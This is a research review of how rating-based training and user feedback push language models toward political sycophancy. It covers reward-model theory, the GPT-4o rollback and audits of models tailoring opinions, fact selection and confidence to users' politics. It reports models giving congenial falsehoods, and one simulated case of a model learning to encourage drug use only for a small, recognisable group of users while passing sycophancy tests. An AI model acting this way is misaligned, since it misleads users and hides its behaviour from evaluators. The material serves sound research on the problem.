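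The other bias is kindness towards the author of the prompt. Suppose raters ignore their own politics and pick the answer that suits the author 60% of the time because it seems more considerate. The agreeing answer then wins 60% of comparisons for left-wing and right-wing authors alike, even if the raters are independent and evenly divided. This would also teach a model to tailor its answers, and giving prompts to separate raters would not stop it. A researcher could tell the two biases apart by looking at raters who disagree with the author, since self-agreement would make them choose against the author's view and kindness would make them choose in favour of it.

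### Thumbs and hearts

Users who press thumbs-up may have asked because they didn't know the answer, or they may be sure of something false. Either way, they will have trouble noticing a congenial error. An agreeable answer also flatters the user's own belief.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined more than 500,000 conversations that Claude users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. A language model flagged conversations in which Claude might have distorted the user's view of reality, for instance by validating questionable beliefs or leaving a misperception unchallenged. The flagged conversations received a higher share of thumbs-up than conversations overall.

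Ratings were also above average when users showed signs of having adopted a false belief. They were well below average when users had followed Claude's advice and showed signs of regretting it. Users can evidently give a chatbot low ratings for a mistake they have noticed, but they may never notice a falsehood that suits them.

These ratings are weaker evidence than a direct comparison, because each applied to a whole conversation and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a franker one. The flagged conversations also covered much more than politics. In a separate sample of Claude conversations, the most common distortions were about what other people were thinking, and the severe cases included users who believed that intelligence services were following them.

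*Who's in Charge?* also gives a reason not to assume that reward models learn to favour everything users like. The researchers had a reward model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses, choose among up to 32 of Claude's responses to prompts designed to elicit problematic ones. Its choices were problematic about as often as unselected responses. The reward model therefore did little to discourage problematic responses, but it didn't show the preference for them that users' ratings would suggest.

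Meta has trained a language model on users' reactions more directly. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a reward model that predicts whether a user of the company's chatbot will react to a response with a heart. Users give hearts to about one response in a thousand, often to end a friendly conversation. They also gave hearts to factual answers that seemed correct to them, but the reward model was poor at telling factual responses from non-factual ones. The researchers concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone and style, and combined it with separate reward models for helpfulness and safety.

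In a live test, the version that gave the most weight to hearts received 28% more of them than the version that gave them no weight. The gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Its responses were more cheerful, which does not necessarily make them false. But a reward model that is poor at telling true claims from false ones gives a warm falsehood and a warm correction about the same score, and a user with a false belief may find it hard to see the correction as warm.

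### Return visits and the choice of which model to release

Engagement data record whether a user keeps talking or comes back the next day, not how the user judged any particular answer. The user's reasons may include speed, habit or help with something unrelated to politics. If being agreed with is also a reason, the chatbot again flatters the user's own beliefs, but engagement is a much weaker signal of that preference than a rating.

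Han and colleagues warn that it can be hard to build a good reward model for something as distant as whether users return. Instead, they trained on heart reactions, which they chose partly because hearts were more strongly associated with return visits than thumbs-up were. Among new users, a 10-point higher share of hearts on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. Engagement can thus affect training even if it isn't in the reward model's training data.

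The demand can also affect which model a company releases. Developers often give a new version to a small group of users and compare its ratings and usage with those of the old one. If they keep the version that users return to more, they select for whatever brought those users back, even if no one compares pairs of answers.

Thumbs ratings and usage both contributed to the best-known case of sycophancy in a commercial chatbot. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more eager to please, and began withdrawing it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also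 acknowledged that user feedback sometimes favours more agreeable responses.

Before the release, some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off. But OpenAI's release checks included no test for sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI looks at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns in such trials, and the favourable results persuaded it to go ahead. Users' approval therefore influenced both the training and the decision to release. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

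One would expect this if author-coupled feedback makes models more sycophantic, but it is a poor test of that conjecture. OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and recent data, and called its explanation an early assessment. It did not report training the same model with ratings from independent raters. Its examples, such as validating doubts, fuelling anger and encouraging impulsive decisions, were also emotional rather than political.

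### Training on simulated users

Before the GPT-4o update, Williams and colleagues studied what could happen if developers repeatedly trained a model on its users' approval. They used other language models to simulate users in several situations. In one, the simulated users asked about contested political topics in ways that revealed their opinions, using 12,800 different opening prompts. The model, a small version of Llama 3, agreed with users fairly often from the start. Training made it agree more strongly, until it endorsed even the most extreme views.

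The researchers set up the simulated users to reward this, so the experiment doesn't measure how many real partisans would. It does show that a model can learn to tailor its political answers to users from their questions and ratings alone, without party labels or instructions to agree with them.

In a second experiment, Williams and colleagues tested whether a small minority of users could have the same effect. A chatbot acted as a therapist, and as few as 2% of users gave it good ratings for encouraging harmful behaviour, such as drug use. The model learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and encouraged only them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Standard tests for sycophancy showed no difference between this model and the original. The researchers did not repeat the experiment with politics. But if tailoring works the same way there, developers couldn't rule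 it out by showing that most users prefer accurate answers, because a small, easily recognised group that reliably rewards congenial falsehoods might be enough to cause it.

Williams and colleagues think paid raters are harder to exploit in this way because a model normally has no information about the person who will judge its answer. It can learn what raters like on average, including their shared mistakes, but it can't adapt to individual raters. The exception is when raters write their own prompts, because those prompts contain clues about them.

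### The missing data

To measure how much demand for congenial falsehoods enters feedback data, researchers would need to know three things about each comparison: the politics of the person who wrote the prompt, the politics of the person who judged the responses, and which response was true. No public data set records all three. The studies of HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena classified claims and responses but did not identify people's parties. Research on partisans, like that of Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, records the rater's party but uses questions that participants did not write.

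PRISM, the public data set that includes the question about South Africa's president, comes closer in some ways. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) presents it as the first feedback data set to focus on value-laden prompts and controversies across cultures, and it links people's ratings to their stated preferences. That makes it useful for studying how people disagree about good answers, but value-laden questions often have no correct answer to record.

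The companies that run chatbots have far more ratings, from people who wrote the prompts themselves and may have revealed their politics in the conversation. To use these ratings for this purpose, a company would have to infer users' parties from private conversations, which many users would resent, and then check the facts in each answer. A smaller study with volunteers would avoid the privacy problem. It could also test the author-coupling conjecture by having Democrats and Republicans rate answers to both their own questions and each other's.

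## How training turns a bias in ratings into model behaviour

If raters slightly favour answers that accept a user's false belief, a model trained on their choices may agree with users far more often than the raters would have liked, or hardly more often than before. Shapira and colleagues took the bias in the ratings as given and worked out what determines its effect on the model.

### How optimisation magnifies a preference

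Their starting point is the usual objective, in which developers maximise average reward minus τ times the distance from the earlier model. They measure the strength of optimisation by β = 1/τ, so a weaker penalty means a larger β. The best possible model under this objective gives response y to prompt x with probability

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × e^(β·r(x, y)) / Z(x)

where π₀(y | x) is the probability that the starting model, the one developers had before this step, gives that response. The reward is r(x, y), and Z(x) is the average of e^(β·r) over the starting model's responses, which makes the probabilities add up to one. In this ideal case, training only changes how common the starting model's responses are. If one response has a reward one point higher than another, its probability grows relative to the other's by a factor of 2.7 at β = 1 and 148 at β = 5.

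Suppose unemployment has fallen, but a user asks why it went up. Suppose also that the starting model accepts the false premise 30% of the time and corrects it 70% of the time, and that raters who see one answer of each kind prefer the agreeing one 60% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this preference implies a reward gap of ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405. If all agreeing answers have the same reward and all corrections have the same lower reward, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(0.405β), or 1.5^β.

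| How often the starting model agrees | β = 1 | β = 3 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 39% | 59% | 76% |
| 1% | 1.5% | 3.3% | 7.1% |
| 0.1% | 0.15% | 0.34% | 0.75% |

At β = 1, the model in the top row still usually corrects the user. At β = 5, it accepts the false premise in 76% of its answers, although raters preferred such answers only 60% of the time.

The model in the bottom row barely changes because it almost never agreed before optimisation. Its odds of agreeing grow by the same factor as those of the other models, so stronger optimisation would eventually change its behaviour too. A model that reports the fall in unemployment every time someone asks a neutral question doesn't necessarily belong in that row, because it might still agree with 30% of the users who say unemployment rose.

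### When agreement rises

Rewards usually vary among agreeing answers and among corrections. Let A(x, y) be 1 if the response endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. Shapira and colleagues prove that, for a given prompt, training changes the share of agreeing responses by

Cov(A, e^(β·r)) / Z(x)

The covariance is over the starting model's responses, and it is positive when agreeing responses tend to have larger values of e^(β·r). Sycophancy as a whole rises exactly when this expression, averaged over prompts that convey a false belief, is above zero. Because A is either 0 or 1, the change can also be written as

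p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z(x)

where p is the share of responses that agreed before training, m₁ is the average of e^(β·r) among agreeing responses and m₀ is the same average among corrections. In the example, with the corrections' reward set to zero and β = 1, this gives 0.3 × 0.7 × (1.5 − 1) / 1.15, or about 9 percentage points. The factor p(1 − p) is close to zero for a model that almost always corrects the user.

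When optimisation is weak, e^(β·r) is close to 1 + β·r, and the change is approximately

β × p(1 − p) × (average reward for agreeing − average reward for correcting)

Agreement then rises if the difference in brackets is positive, in other words if there is a reward tilt.

The tilt comes from mixed pairs, in which raters compare an agreeing answer with a correcting one. Comparing two corrections can only show which correction is better. If P is the probability that raters choose the agreeing answer in a mixed pair, the log-odds of that choice are ln(P/(1 − P)). Shapira and colleagues call the average of these log-odds across mixed pairs the mixed-pair bias. If the Bradley–Terry formula describes the raters' choices exactly, this bias equals the gap in average reward between agreeing and correcting answers.

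Real choices rarely fit the formula exactly, and when they don't, the two numbers can have opposite signs. But a large enough bias still guarantees a tilt. If the fitted probabilities are wrong by 5 percentage points on average, and all the true and fitted probabilities lie between 20% and 80%, a mixed-pair bias above 0.31 is enough, and the bias in the example is 0.405.

### Why a majority for agreement is not enough

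A 60% preference has log-odds of 0.405 and a 99% preference has log-odds of 4.6, so one near-unanimous choice counts about eleven times as much as a 60–40 split. Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine-tenths of mixed pairs, but only 1% of the time in the remaining tenth. Raters then choose the agreeing answer in 54% of all comparisons, but the average log-odds is 0.9 × 0.405 − 0.1 × 4.6, or about −0.09, so the average reward favours correction.

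The effect of stronger optimisation depends on why those lopsided results occurred. If, for example, one correction in ten is so clear that almost everyone prefers it, training would make those corrections much more common, and the model that began by agreeing 30% of the time would agree only 4% of the time at β = 1.

Another possibility is that one agreeing answer in ten is so crude that almost nobody chooses it. Shapira and colleagues use this kind of case in their proof. Agreement then falls only until β reaches about 0.1. By β = 1, it has risen to 37%, because training has nearly eliminated the crude answers and made the more skilful agreeing answers more common. If raters penalise only clumsy flattery, training mostly makes the model's flattery more skilful. Training can reinforce excellent corrections instead, provided that the starting model sometimes produces them.

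### Measuring the tilt

To find out how common reward tilt is, Shapira and colleagues took questions from general-knowledge tests such as TriviaQA and TruthfulQA, which is built around common misconceptions. In some prompts the user suggested an answer but said they were unsure, and in others the user challenged an answer the model had already given. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses from a model told to support the user's position and 64 from a model told to put factual accuracy first. They then scored all 128 with public reward models that other developers had trained on human comparisons.

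The average reward was higher for correcting the user on most prompts, but it was higher for agreeing on roughly 30% to 40% of them, and slightly more often when the user challenged an earlier answer. The share was similar for reward models with about 0.4 billion, 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, so using a larger model did not remove the problem.

These figures are a rough guide to political falsehoods, because most of the questions were not political and the responses were written to instructions. The two instructions may also have produced different styles, and the researchers did not control for length or warmth, so some of the bias could be a preference for encouraging prose. Some of it may also be harmless, since the paper's list of prompts includes a version in which the user suggests the correct answer, and one sample question asks for the model's favourite colour.

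The researchers also tested whether the tilt predicts behaviour. They used best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N responses and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. This optimises the output for reward without retraining the model. If a model agrees 30% of the time and agreeing responses always score higher than the others, the response picked from four will agree 76% of the time. If agreeing responses always score lower, the figure falls to less than 1%.

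Real scores overlap, so the effect is less extreme, but it went in the predicted direction. As N grew, the selected responses became more sycophantic on prompts where the researchers had measured a tilt towards agreement, and less sycophantic where the tilt was towards correction. They had measured the tilt on responses from a different model, which makes the result more convincing. They also found that a ready-made model was more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it. This is weaker support for the theory because it comes from a single model that they did not train themselves.

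Sharma and colleagues had earlier tested the reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2. That reward model was based on a mixture of human and AI judgements. On the 266 misconceptions, it scored a persuasive agreeing response above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the mistake above the agreeing response, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing response still scored higher 45% of the time. How often a reward model scores a falsehood higher can thus depend heavily on how good the competing correction is.

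Optimising against this reward model had mixed effects. When Sharma and colleagues used it to select the best of up to 32 responses, the selected responses were less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, the model became more likely to repeat the poetry mistake and to praise arguments that the user liked. The same reward model can have opposite effects because the covariance depends on the responses the starting model tends to give. The two procedures also used different prompts.

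### Whether agreement comes before preference training

Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began, so something earlier in its training must have contributed. Researchers have argued about the role of earlier training since Perez and colleagues (2022) tested models with short biographies. Each biography gave an imaginary user's views, followed by a related question and two answers, one of which matched those views. According to Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Perez and colleagues found that large pretrained models already agreed with the user, and that RLHF neither added to this nor removed it. Wei and colleagues (2023) likewise found that Google's larger PaLM models agreed with users before any further training, and did so more after they were trained to follow instructions.

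Other pretrained models behaved differently. The blogger nostalgebraist ran one of the same tests on OpenAI's models in *openai base models are not sycophantic at any size* (2023). The pretrained model davinci agreed with the user 56.7% of the time and davinci-002 52.6%, where 50% would mean no tendency either way. Only some of the models with further training were clearly sycophantic. The model in the earlier study that supposedly had no further training may have already learned to imitate a polite assistant, which could explain the difference.

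Developers of a few open models now publish a copy from each stage of training, so researchers can track how a model changes. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) did this for SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, which have between 3 and 8 billion parameters. It measured how often each copy abandoned a correct answer under pressure, sided with the user's opinions and flattered people who asked for personal advice. Preference training increased sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The models were already about as sycophantic as the finished versions by the end of supervised fine-tuning, the earlier stage in which a model imitates example conversations.

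The opinion test includes political questions based on the same kind of biography. The table shows how often each model took the user's side.

| Stage | SmolLM3 | OLMo 3 | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 69.8% | 62.8% | 66.6% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 92.3% | 70.1% | 86.9% |
| After preference training | 91.0% | 75.2% | 90.8% |
| Finished model | 90.8% | 93.0% | 93.1% |

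OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3 all sided with the user well over half the time before they were trained to hold a conversation. Preference training raised that rate by 5.1 points for OLMo 3 and 3.9 for Tülu 3, and barely changed it for SmolLM3. OLMo 3's largest increase, nearly 18 points, came afterwards, during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Raters' political tastes don't obviously explain that increase. The questions concern opinions, and the figures leave out answers that took no clear side, so the results don't show how often these models endorse political falsehoods.

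The timing also depends on what kind of agreement researchers measure. Yao and colleagues tested 13 model versions from five open families on multiple-choice questions. Every pretrained model shifted towards an answer that someone in the prompt suggested, and shifted more for a professor than for a stranger who was usually wrong. But pretrained models mostly kept their answers when the user objected without giving a reason. Every model with further training changed its answer after such objections more often than its pretrained version did.

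A user who asks why unemployment went up when it didn't puts the false claim in the prompt, so a model's willingness to accept it may well start in pretraining. If the model corrects the user and the user insists, later training matters more. Preference training made OLMo 2 more likely to give in, but made Tülu 3 less likely to.

Yao and colleagues also found that further training made models much more certain of their answers. In a single question, this certainty often kept a user's suggestion from changing a correct answer, even though the suggestion influenced the model just as much as before. It helped much less in conversation. When a user replied that the answer was something else, several finished models gave up their most confident answers almost as readily as their least confident ones. The theory's reassuring result about models that rarely agree therefore doesn't apply to every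 model that is confident of the facts.

### What the comparisons of stages can and cannot test

Yang and colleagues found that preference training raised the rate at which OLMo 3 gave in to pressure only from 60.5% to 63.8%. Blank and colleagues measured a much larger rise, from 12% to 32%, but they mostly had the user object without naming another answer. Yang and colleagues named a wrong answer and often supported it with invented evidence. OLMo 3 gave in to that most of the time even before preference training, which left less room for an increase.

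Blank and colleagues also checked whether OLMo 3's preference data could have taught it to agree in the way Shapira and colleagues describe. When only one of two responses endorsed a user's false premise, that response was the preferred one 10.6% of the time, compared with 87.3% when the premise was true. A reward model that learned this pattern would favour correcting users who are wrong, yet OLMo 3 gave in to them more often after training. This behaviour seems to have come from the models that wrote the responses, so preference training can make a model sycophantic without amplifying a reward tilt.

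No human raters chose the preferred responses in the data for OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, and SmolLM3 reused Tülu 3's preference data. Comparing these models' training stages therefore shows little about what happens when developers train on partisan users' choices. Human preferences may also have influenced the earlier stages indirectly. As Yang and colleagues acknowledge, larger models that had themselves been through preference training wrote many of the example conversations.

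The theory predicts that preference training increases sycophancy when the reward favours agreement among the responses a model already gives, and reduces it when the reward favours correction. If reward models differ in which they favour, sycophancy should rise in some models and fall in others. The theory doesn't predict that sycophancy begins with preference training. To test the theory properly, researchers would need to measure, before training, how strongly a developer's own reward model favours agreement over correction, then compare that with the change in behaviour, prompt by prompt.

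Prompt-level results matter because an average can hide large changes. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) followed 741 copies of models from 30 open lineages, mainly using short moral dilemmas. The researchers wrote the model's first verdict themselves, then had a user disagree with it. In most lineages, the tendency to give way was present before any fine-tuning, and later training moved the average modestly up or down.

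But fine-tuning and preference training largely determined which questions a finished model gave way on most. Huang and Cai tried to predict those questions for one version of Tülu 3 from the behaviour of other models. Using the model's own checkpoint from the preference stage removed 85% of the error that remained after accounting for answers the model changed without pressure. Using a model that other developers had trained from the same pretrained base removed only 19%. Average sycophancy could therefore stay the same after preference training even if the model became more willing to give way about unemployment and less willing about something else.

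## Whether models tell different partisans different things

Researchers test whether models tailor political answers by asking the same question while changing the information the model has about the user. Several large studies did this in 2026, and nearly all found that answers moved towards the user's side. Most of that movement was in opinions. There is less evidence about factual answers, but it is more reassuring.

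Suppose again that unemployment fell from 6% to 5% during a president's term, and that a critic and an admirer of the president ask the same chatbot about those years. It could tailor its answers in four ways:

- It could assert different facts, telling the critic that unemployment rose and the admirer that it fell.
- It could state the same fact with different confidence, telling the admirer that the rate fell and the critic that it fell according to official figures, which some people dispute.
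- It could select different true facts, such as slow wage growth for the critic and new jobs for the admirer.
- It could mirror opinions, agreeing with the critic that the president handled the economy badly and with the admirer that the president handled it well.

If a model makes contradictory factual claims to different users, it has told at least one of them a falsehood. If it makes the same claim to both but with different confidence, the difference amounts to a falsehood only if it makes a settled question sound open. A model can also leave users with a lopsided picture by selecting which facts to mention or by mirroring their opinions, but these aren't congenial falsehoods.

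### Opinions that follow the user

The biggest shifts appear on questions of opinion. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) put political survey questions to six models, including OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, and collected 30,990 responses. Most of the questions came from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans of both parties, so the researchers could see which party's answers each response resembled.

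On the 500 questions that divided the parties most, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats than Republicans 70% to 77% of the time when the prompt gave no information about the asker. When the researchers added the sentence "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question," the share fell to between 14% and 43%, a drop of 28 to 62 percentage points depending on the model. When the sentence said "progressive Democrat" instead, the share was between 85% and 93%. The researchers also measured how far the models' answers were from those of each party's supporters, and found that the shift for the conservative was about eight times as large as the shift for the progressive.

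Much of this asymmetry looks like a ceiling effect. A model that already gives the Democratic answer to three-quarters of the questions has little room to move further left, and the models that started furthest left moved furthest right for the conservative. Törnberg and Schimmel think the models had also guessed who was asking. When they asked the models which answer the person wanted to hear, without giving any information about the person, the models named the Democratic answer 75% of the time, not much less than the 87% for a declared progressive. When they asked for a description of the likely asker, 94% of the responses mentioned a researcher, a pollster or an academic.

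If that guess explained most of the lean to the left, describing the asker differently should have removed much of it. Törnberg and Schimmel did this on 30 questions. Describing the asker as a retiree or an ordinary American moved the answers to the right less than a tenth as much as describing a conservative Republican did. The models therefore probably have a fixed slant to the left as well as a tendency to tailor their answers to the asker. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that the lean is real, and argue only that a single prompt can't separate it from the model's response to an imagined audience.

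The tendency also appears outside the United States. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) asked models questions from national election surveys in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia, adding short biographies of the user. In the eight models that gave enough usable answers, responses to liberals and conservatives differed by 0.61 to 1.48 points on a five-point scale. The user's stated ideology had far more effect than race, gender, age or education. Researchers at the State University of Campinas found that models also mirror users' declared views in Brazilian politics (La Banca, 2026).

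People seldom begin a chat by announcing their ideology, so Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, tested six systems with 7,500 scripted conversations that were closer to ordinary use. In the abortion conversations, the user revealed a view over several turns of small talk, asked whether abortion should be legal, and then pressed twice for a direct answer. Two language models scored the answers from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases).

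OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took a position 93% of the time, and its answers averaged 4.8 for strongly conservative users and 8.4 for strongly liberal ones. The other five systems declined to give a view in 76% to 100% of their answers, but some of them had already taken sides. Just before the question, DeepSeek's replies to the user's own statements averaged 2.9 for strong conservatives and 6.9 for strong liberals. Claude Opus 4.8 varied in how often it gave a view of its own, doing so 35% of the time for strongly conservative users and about 3% of the time for everyone else, though some of the views it gave conservatives were liberal.

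Most of this was agreement with a view the user had just expressed, which is not quite the same as catering to a party. To see whether the agreement extended to other issues, Timoneda had the users in the abortion conversations then ask about gun control, which they hadn't mentioned. Only Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, varied its answers about gun control with what the user had said about abortion. The other systems could place users correctly on a scale from conservative to liberal, but they didn't adjust their answers about guns to match.

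### Different selections of true facts

Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, give the clearest evidence that models choose facts to suit the user. They wrote 450 short news reports, each with evidence for both sides of a policy question. In one, stricter air quality rules led to 22% more investment in renewable energy projects but also raised manufacturers' compliance costs by 12%. They then asked 13 models to comment on the reports, using prompts that included a profile of the user's political group, the user's opinion of the news, both, or neither.

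Three language models, two of which were also among the 13, judged whether each comment presented one side's facts and left out the other's. They found this in 9% of comments when the model writing the comment had no information about the user, 20% when it had the profile, 28% when it had the opinion and 39% when it had both. A user who dislikes regulation might therefore read about the compliance costs but not the new investment, even if every sentence is true. Mullainathan and Shleifer describe the same kind of slanting in newspapers.

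The judges also scored how far each comment leaned to the left or right, and these scores suggest that a model's reaction to a user's political profile is separate from its reaction to an opinion the user states. All 13 models moved towards the politics implied by the profile. Most also moved towards the stated opinion, but the models that reacted most to profiles tended to react least to opinions. Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, reacted very strongly to profiles but moved slightly away from stated opinions. When a user from the Committed Conservatives group expressed a left-wing view, Kimi's comments shifted to the right. A test in which users only state opinions would not detect that such a model adapts to its users' politics.

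The wording of a question can also reveal the user's politics. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues compared questions that emphasised, for example, the pressure immigrants put on public services with questions that emphasised their contribution to economic growth. When models answered in their own words, the emphasis shifted their stance by 0.7 to 2.2 points out of five. The researchers warn that an answer may simply be addressing the consideration the user raised. The result is still relevant to the user who asks why unemployment went up so much, but the experiment tested how premises affect a model's stance, not whether models repeat false premises.

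In all these experiments, the researchers decided what the model would know about the user. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) used real conversation histories instead. For two weeks, 38 American students asked a chatbot whatever they normally would. The researchers then had two models explain a possible government policy on each of ten topics, once with the student's history and once without it. The students rated, on a four-point scale, how closely each explanation matched their own politics.

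Giving the model the student's history made no significant difference by itself. The explanations moved towards the student's politics only when the model could work out what those politics were. A history from which the model inferred the student's views very accurately raised the rating by a quarter to half a point compared with one that revealed nothing. The students judged Claude Sonnet 4's guess about their politics at least somewhat accurate in 45% of cases, and GPT-4.1 Mini's in 71%. Since the models could choose any policy, the shift was in which proposals they picked and how they presented them, not in whether they got facts right. The size of the effect is uncertain with 38 people, but the result suggests that someone who mostly asks about coursework and recipes will get little political tailoring.

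### Different confidence and different facts

Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026), in *AI Pandering*, come closest to testing whether models give different partisans different facts. They had a language model play users with five political outlooks, from the populist right to the anti-establishment left, and debate immigration, elections and vaccines with ChatGPT and Grok. The simulated users argued from their values without naming their ideology. They all asked the same factual questions at the end of each conversation.

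One question was whether many illegal immigrants had voted in the 2020 presidential election. ChatGPT plainly said no in more than 85% of its answers to centrists and liberals, but in only about 60% to 70% of those to the populist right. For Grok, the figure fell from about 75% for liberals to 65% for the populist right. The softer answers typically acknowledged "concerns" or "allegations" before saying that investigations had found no evidence. Both groups of users would usually learn the same fact, but the people most likely to doubt it would get a less direct answer.

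The researchers found little sign of this on their other two questions. In practically every answer, ChatGPT denied that vaccines do more harm than good, even when the user had just argued that drug companies and regulators were corrupt. Its account of what causes global warming also did not depend on the user. Grok's answers varied slightly on both topics. Bisbee and colleagues suggest that the election question leaves more room to hedge, whereas anything short of a "no" about vaccines could be taken for medical misinformation.

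The chatbots' answers varied more with the user's politics when they had to give a number than when they answered in writing. The researchers asked them how confident one can be, from 0 to 100, that humans are causing global warming, that the 2020 elections were secure and that vaccines don't cause autism. A doubtful user may well take a somewhat lower number as support, although it isn't a false statement.

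*AI Pandering* also reports that the chatbots moved towards the user's initial view in 60% to 90% of conversations and recommended different news sources to different users. Ordinary users would probably see less of this. The study's simulated users were instructed to win the argument and expressed their politics more clearly and consistently than most people do, so the researchers treat their estimates as an upper limit. A chatbot that shifts its position after several rounds of debate may also be responding to the user's arguments, at least on a subject like immigration, where both sides have some good ones.

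Timoneda found one system that did give some users different facts. The table shows the average answers in the conversations about climate change, where a score of 10 meant that warming is serious and caused by humans.

| System | User who revealed nothing | Strongly sceptical user | User who strongly accepted the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 9.8 | 9.8 | 9.9 |
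| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Gemma 4 | 10.0 | 9.5 | 10.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 9.6 | 6.8 | 8.4 |

Four of the systems gave everyone the same answer. Google's Gemma rarely departed from the science but avoided taking a position in nearly half of its answers to sceptics. Most of Grok's answers to sceptics accepted that humans are warming the planet but played down how serious it is. About a quarter sided with the sceptic outright, calling the warming mostly natural and the threat exaggerated. Those answers are congenial falsehoods. Grok was able to give the scientific view, and did so to people who had revealed nothing about themselves. Its answers moved back towards the science, by 0.85 points on average, each time the user pressed for a direct reply.

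Grok was steadier on climate in the experiment by Bisbee and colleagues than in Timoneda's, possibly because the users in the first experiment had argued only about other subjects. Grok would have had to infer that a populist conservative doubts climate science, whereas Timoneda's users had said that they doubted it. The two studies also used different versions of Grok's conversations and different scoring, which could explain the difference instead.

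On this evidence, most leading chatbots don't change well-known scientific facts to suit the user's politics. But companies have strong reasons to insist on firm answers about climate change and vaccines, and false claims about these topics are well known. None of these studies checked answers about everyday political statistics, such as whether unemployment rose under a particular president. Models may be less firm about these statistics, since developers are less likely to have prepared for each mistaken belief about them.

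### Steering and moderation

Some researchers doubt that a shift towards the user's politics should be called sycophancy. Batzner and colleagues (2025), who tested models on the positions of German political parties, prefer the term steerability, meaning that a model can adopt a political position when the prompt supplies one. According to Fu and colleagues, Batzner and colleagues distinguish prompts in which users describe themselves ("I am") from prompts that assign the model a role ("You are"). If both kinds of prompt shift a model's answers in much the same way, the model may be adapting to whatever political identity the prompt contains, with no special tendency to please the user.

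This objection is reasonable for opinions. A conservative who asks for a view on taxes may want the best conservative case, and a model that gives it is being useful. The content of the answer can't show whether the model was flattering the user or following a hint. The objection is weaker for conversations like Timoneda's, in which users revealed their views in small talk and then asked the system for its own answer. It also doesn't excuse false statements. A climate sceptic who is told that warming is mostly natural has received a congenial falsehood, whether the model was flattering them or following a hint.

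John Burn-Murdoch was more optimistic, arguing in the Financial Times in spring 2026 that chatbots nudge people away from extreme positions and towards moderate, expert-aligned ones. According to a critical article by James Rosen-Birch in UnHerd (2026), Burn-Murdoch told half of a set of simulated users what to believe, based on survey data, had all of them discuss politics with the main chatbots, and then estimated each user's new opinion as 80% of the original position and 20% of the chatbot's.

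Rosen-Birch objects that the 20% has no proper basis. Burn-Murdoch took it from research on models instructed to persuade people, which ordinary chatbots are not, and language models playing users may not change their minds as people do. The method also can't rule out tailoring. Suppose a conservative at 9 on a ten-point scale gets an answer at 7, and a liberal at 1 gets an answer at 3. The formula moves each of them 20% of the way to the answer, to 8.6 and 1.4, so both move towards the centre even though the chatbot told them very different things.

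Still, Burn-Murdoch could be right about the effect on society. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment with real people, an ordinary chatbot brought opposing sides closer together even though it favoured the user's leaning. An answer can lean towards the user and still be more moderate than the user, so tailored answers need not cause polarisation. But a moderate answer can still be wrong. If unemployment fell by a point, telling a critic of the president that it barely changed would be moderate but false.

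### What could cause the tailoring

If preference training is responsible, a model should tailor its answers more after that stage than before it, and most where raters rewarded tailoring. Williams and colleagues' simulation showed that a model can learn political tailoring from users' ratings alone, but not that commercial models learned it that way. The open models that Yang and colleagues tested already tended to take the user's side before preference training, which added little to that tendency. At least four other explanations could account for some of the findings on tailoring.

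A model may have learned to tell different partisans different things by imitating partisan text. People who write "illegal immigrants" and people who write "undocumented migrants" mostly argue for different policies, often to readers who agree with them. A model that has learned to continue such text should respond to political vocabulary even when nobody states a preference, and even before any training on ratings. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found the first of these effects. Swapping politically loaded terms in otherwise matching questions reversed the side a model supported in 16.9% of comparisons for models with public weights and 4.2% for closed ones.

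But imitation doesn't explain why a model would agree with users rather than argue with them. Partisan writing includes plenty of quarrels, and a model that only continued text might answer a conservative's remark with a liberal's retort. The pretrained OpenAI models that nostalgebraist tested showed almost no tendency to side with the user. A model probably learns what each side thinks through imitation, and later training strongly influences whether it uses that knowledge to agree.

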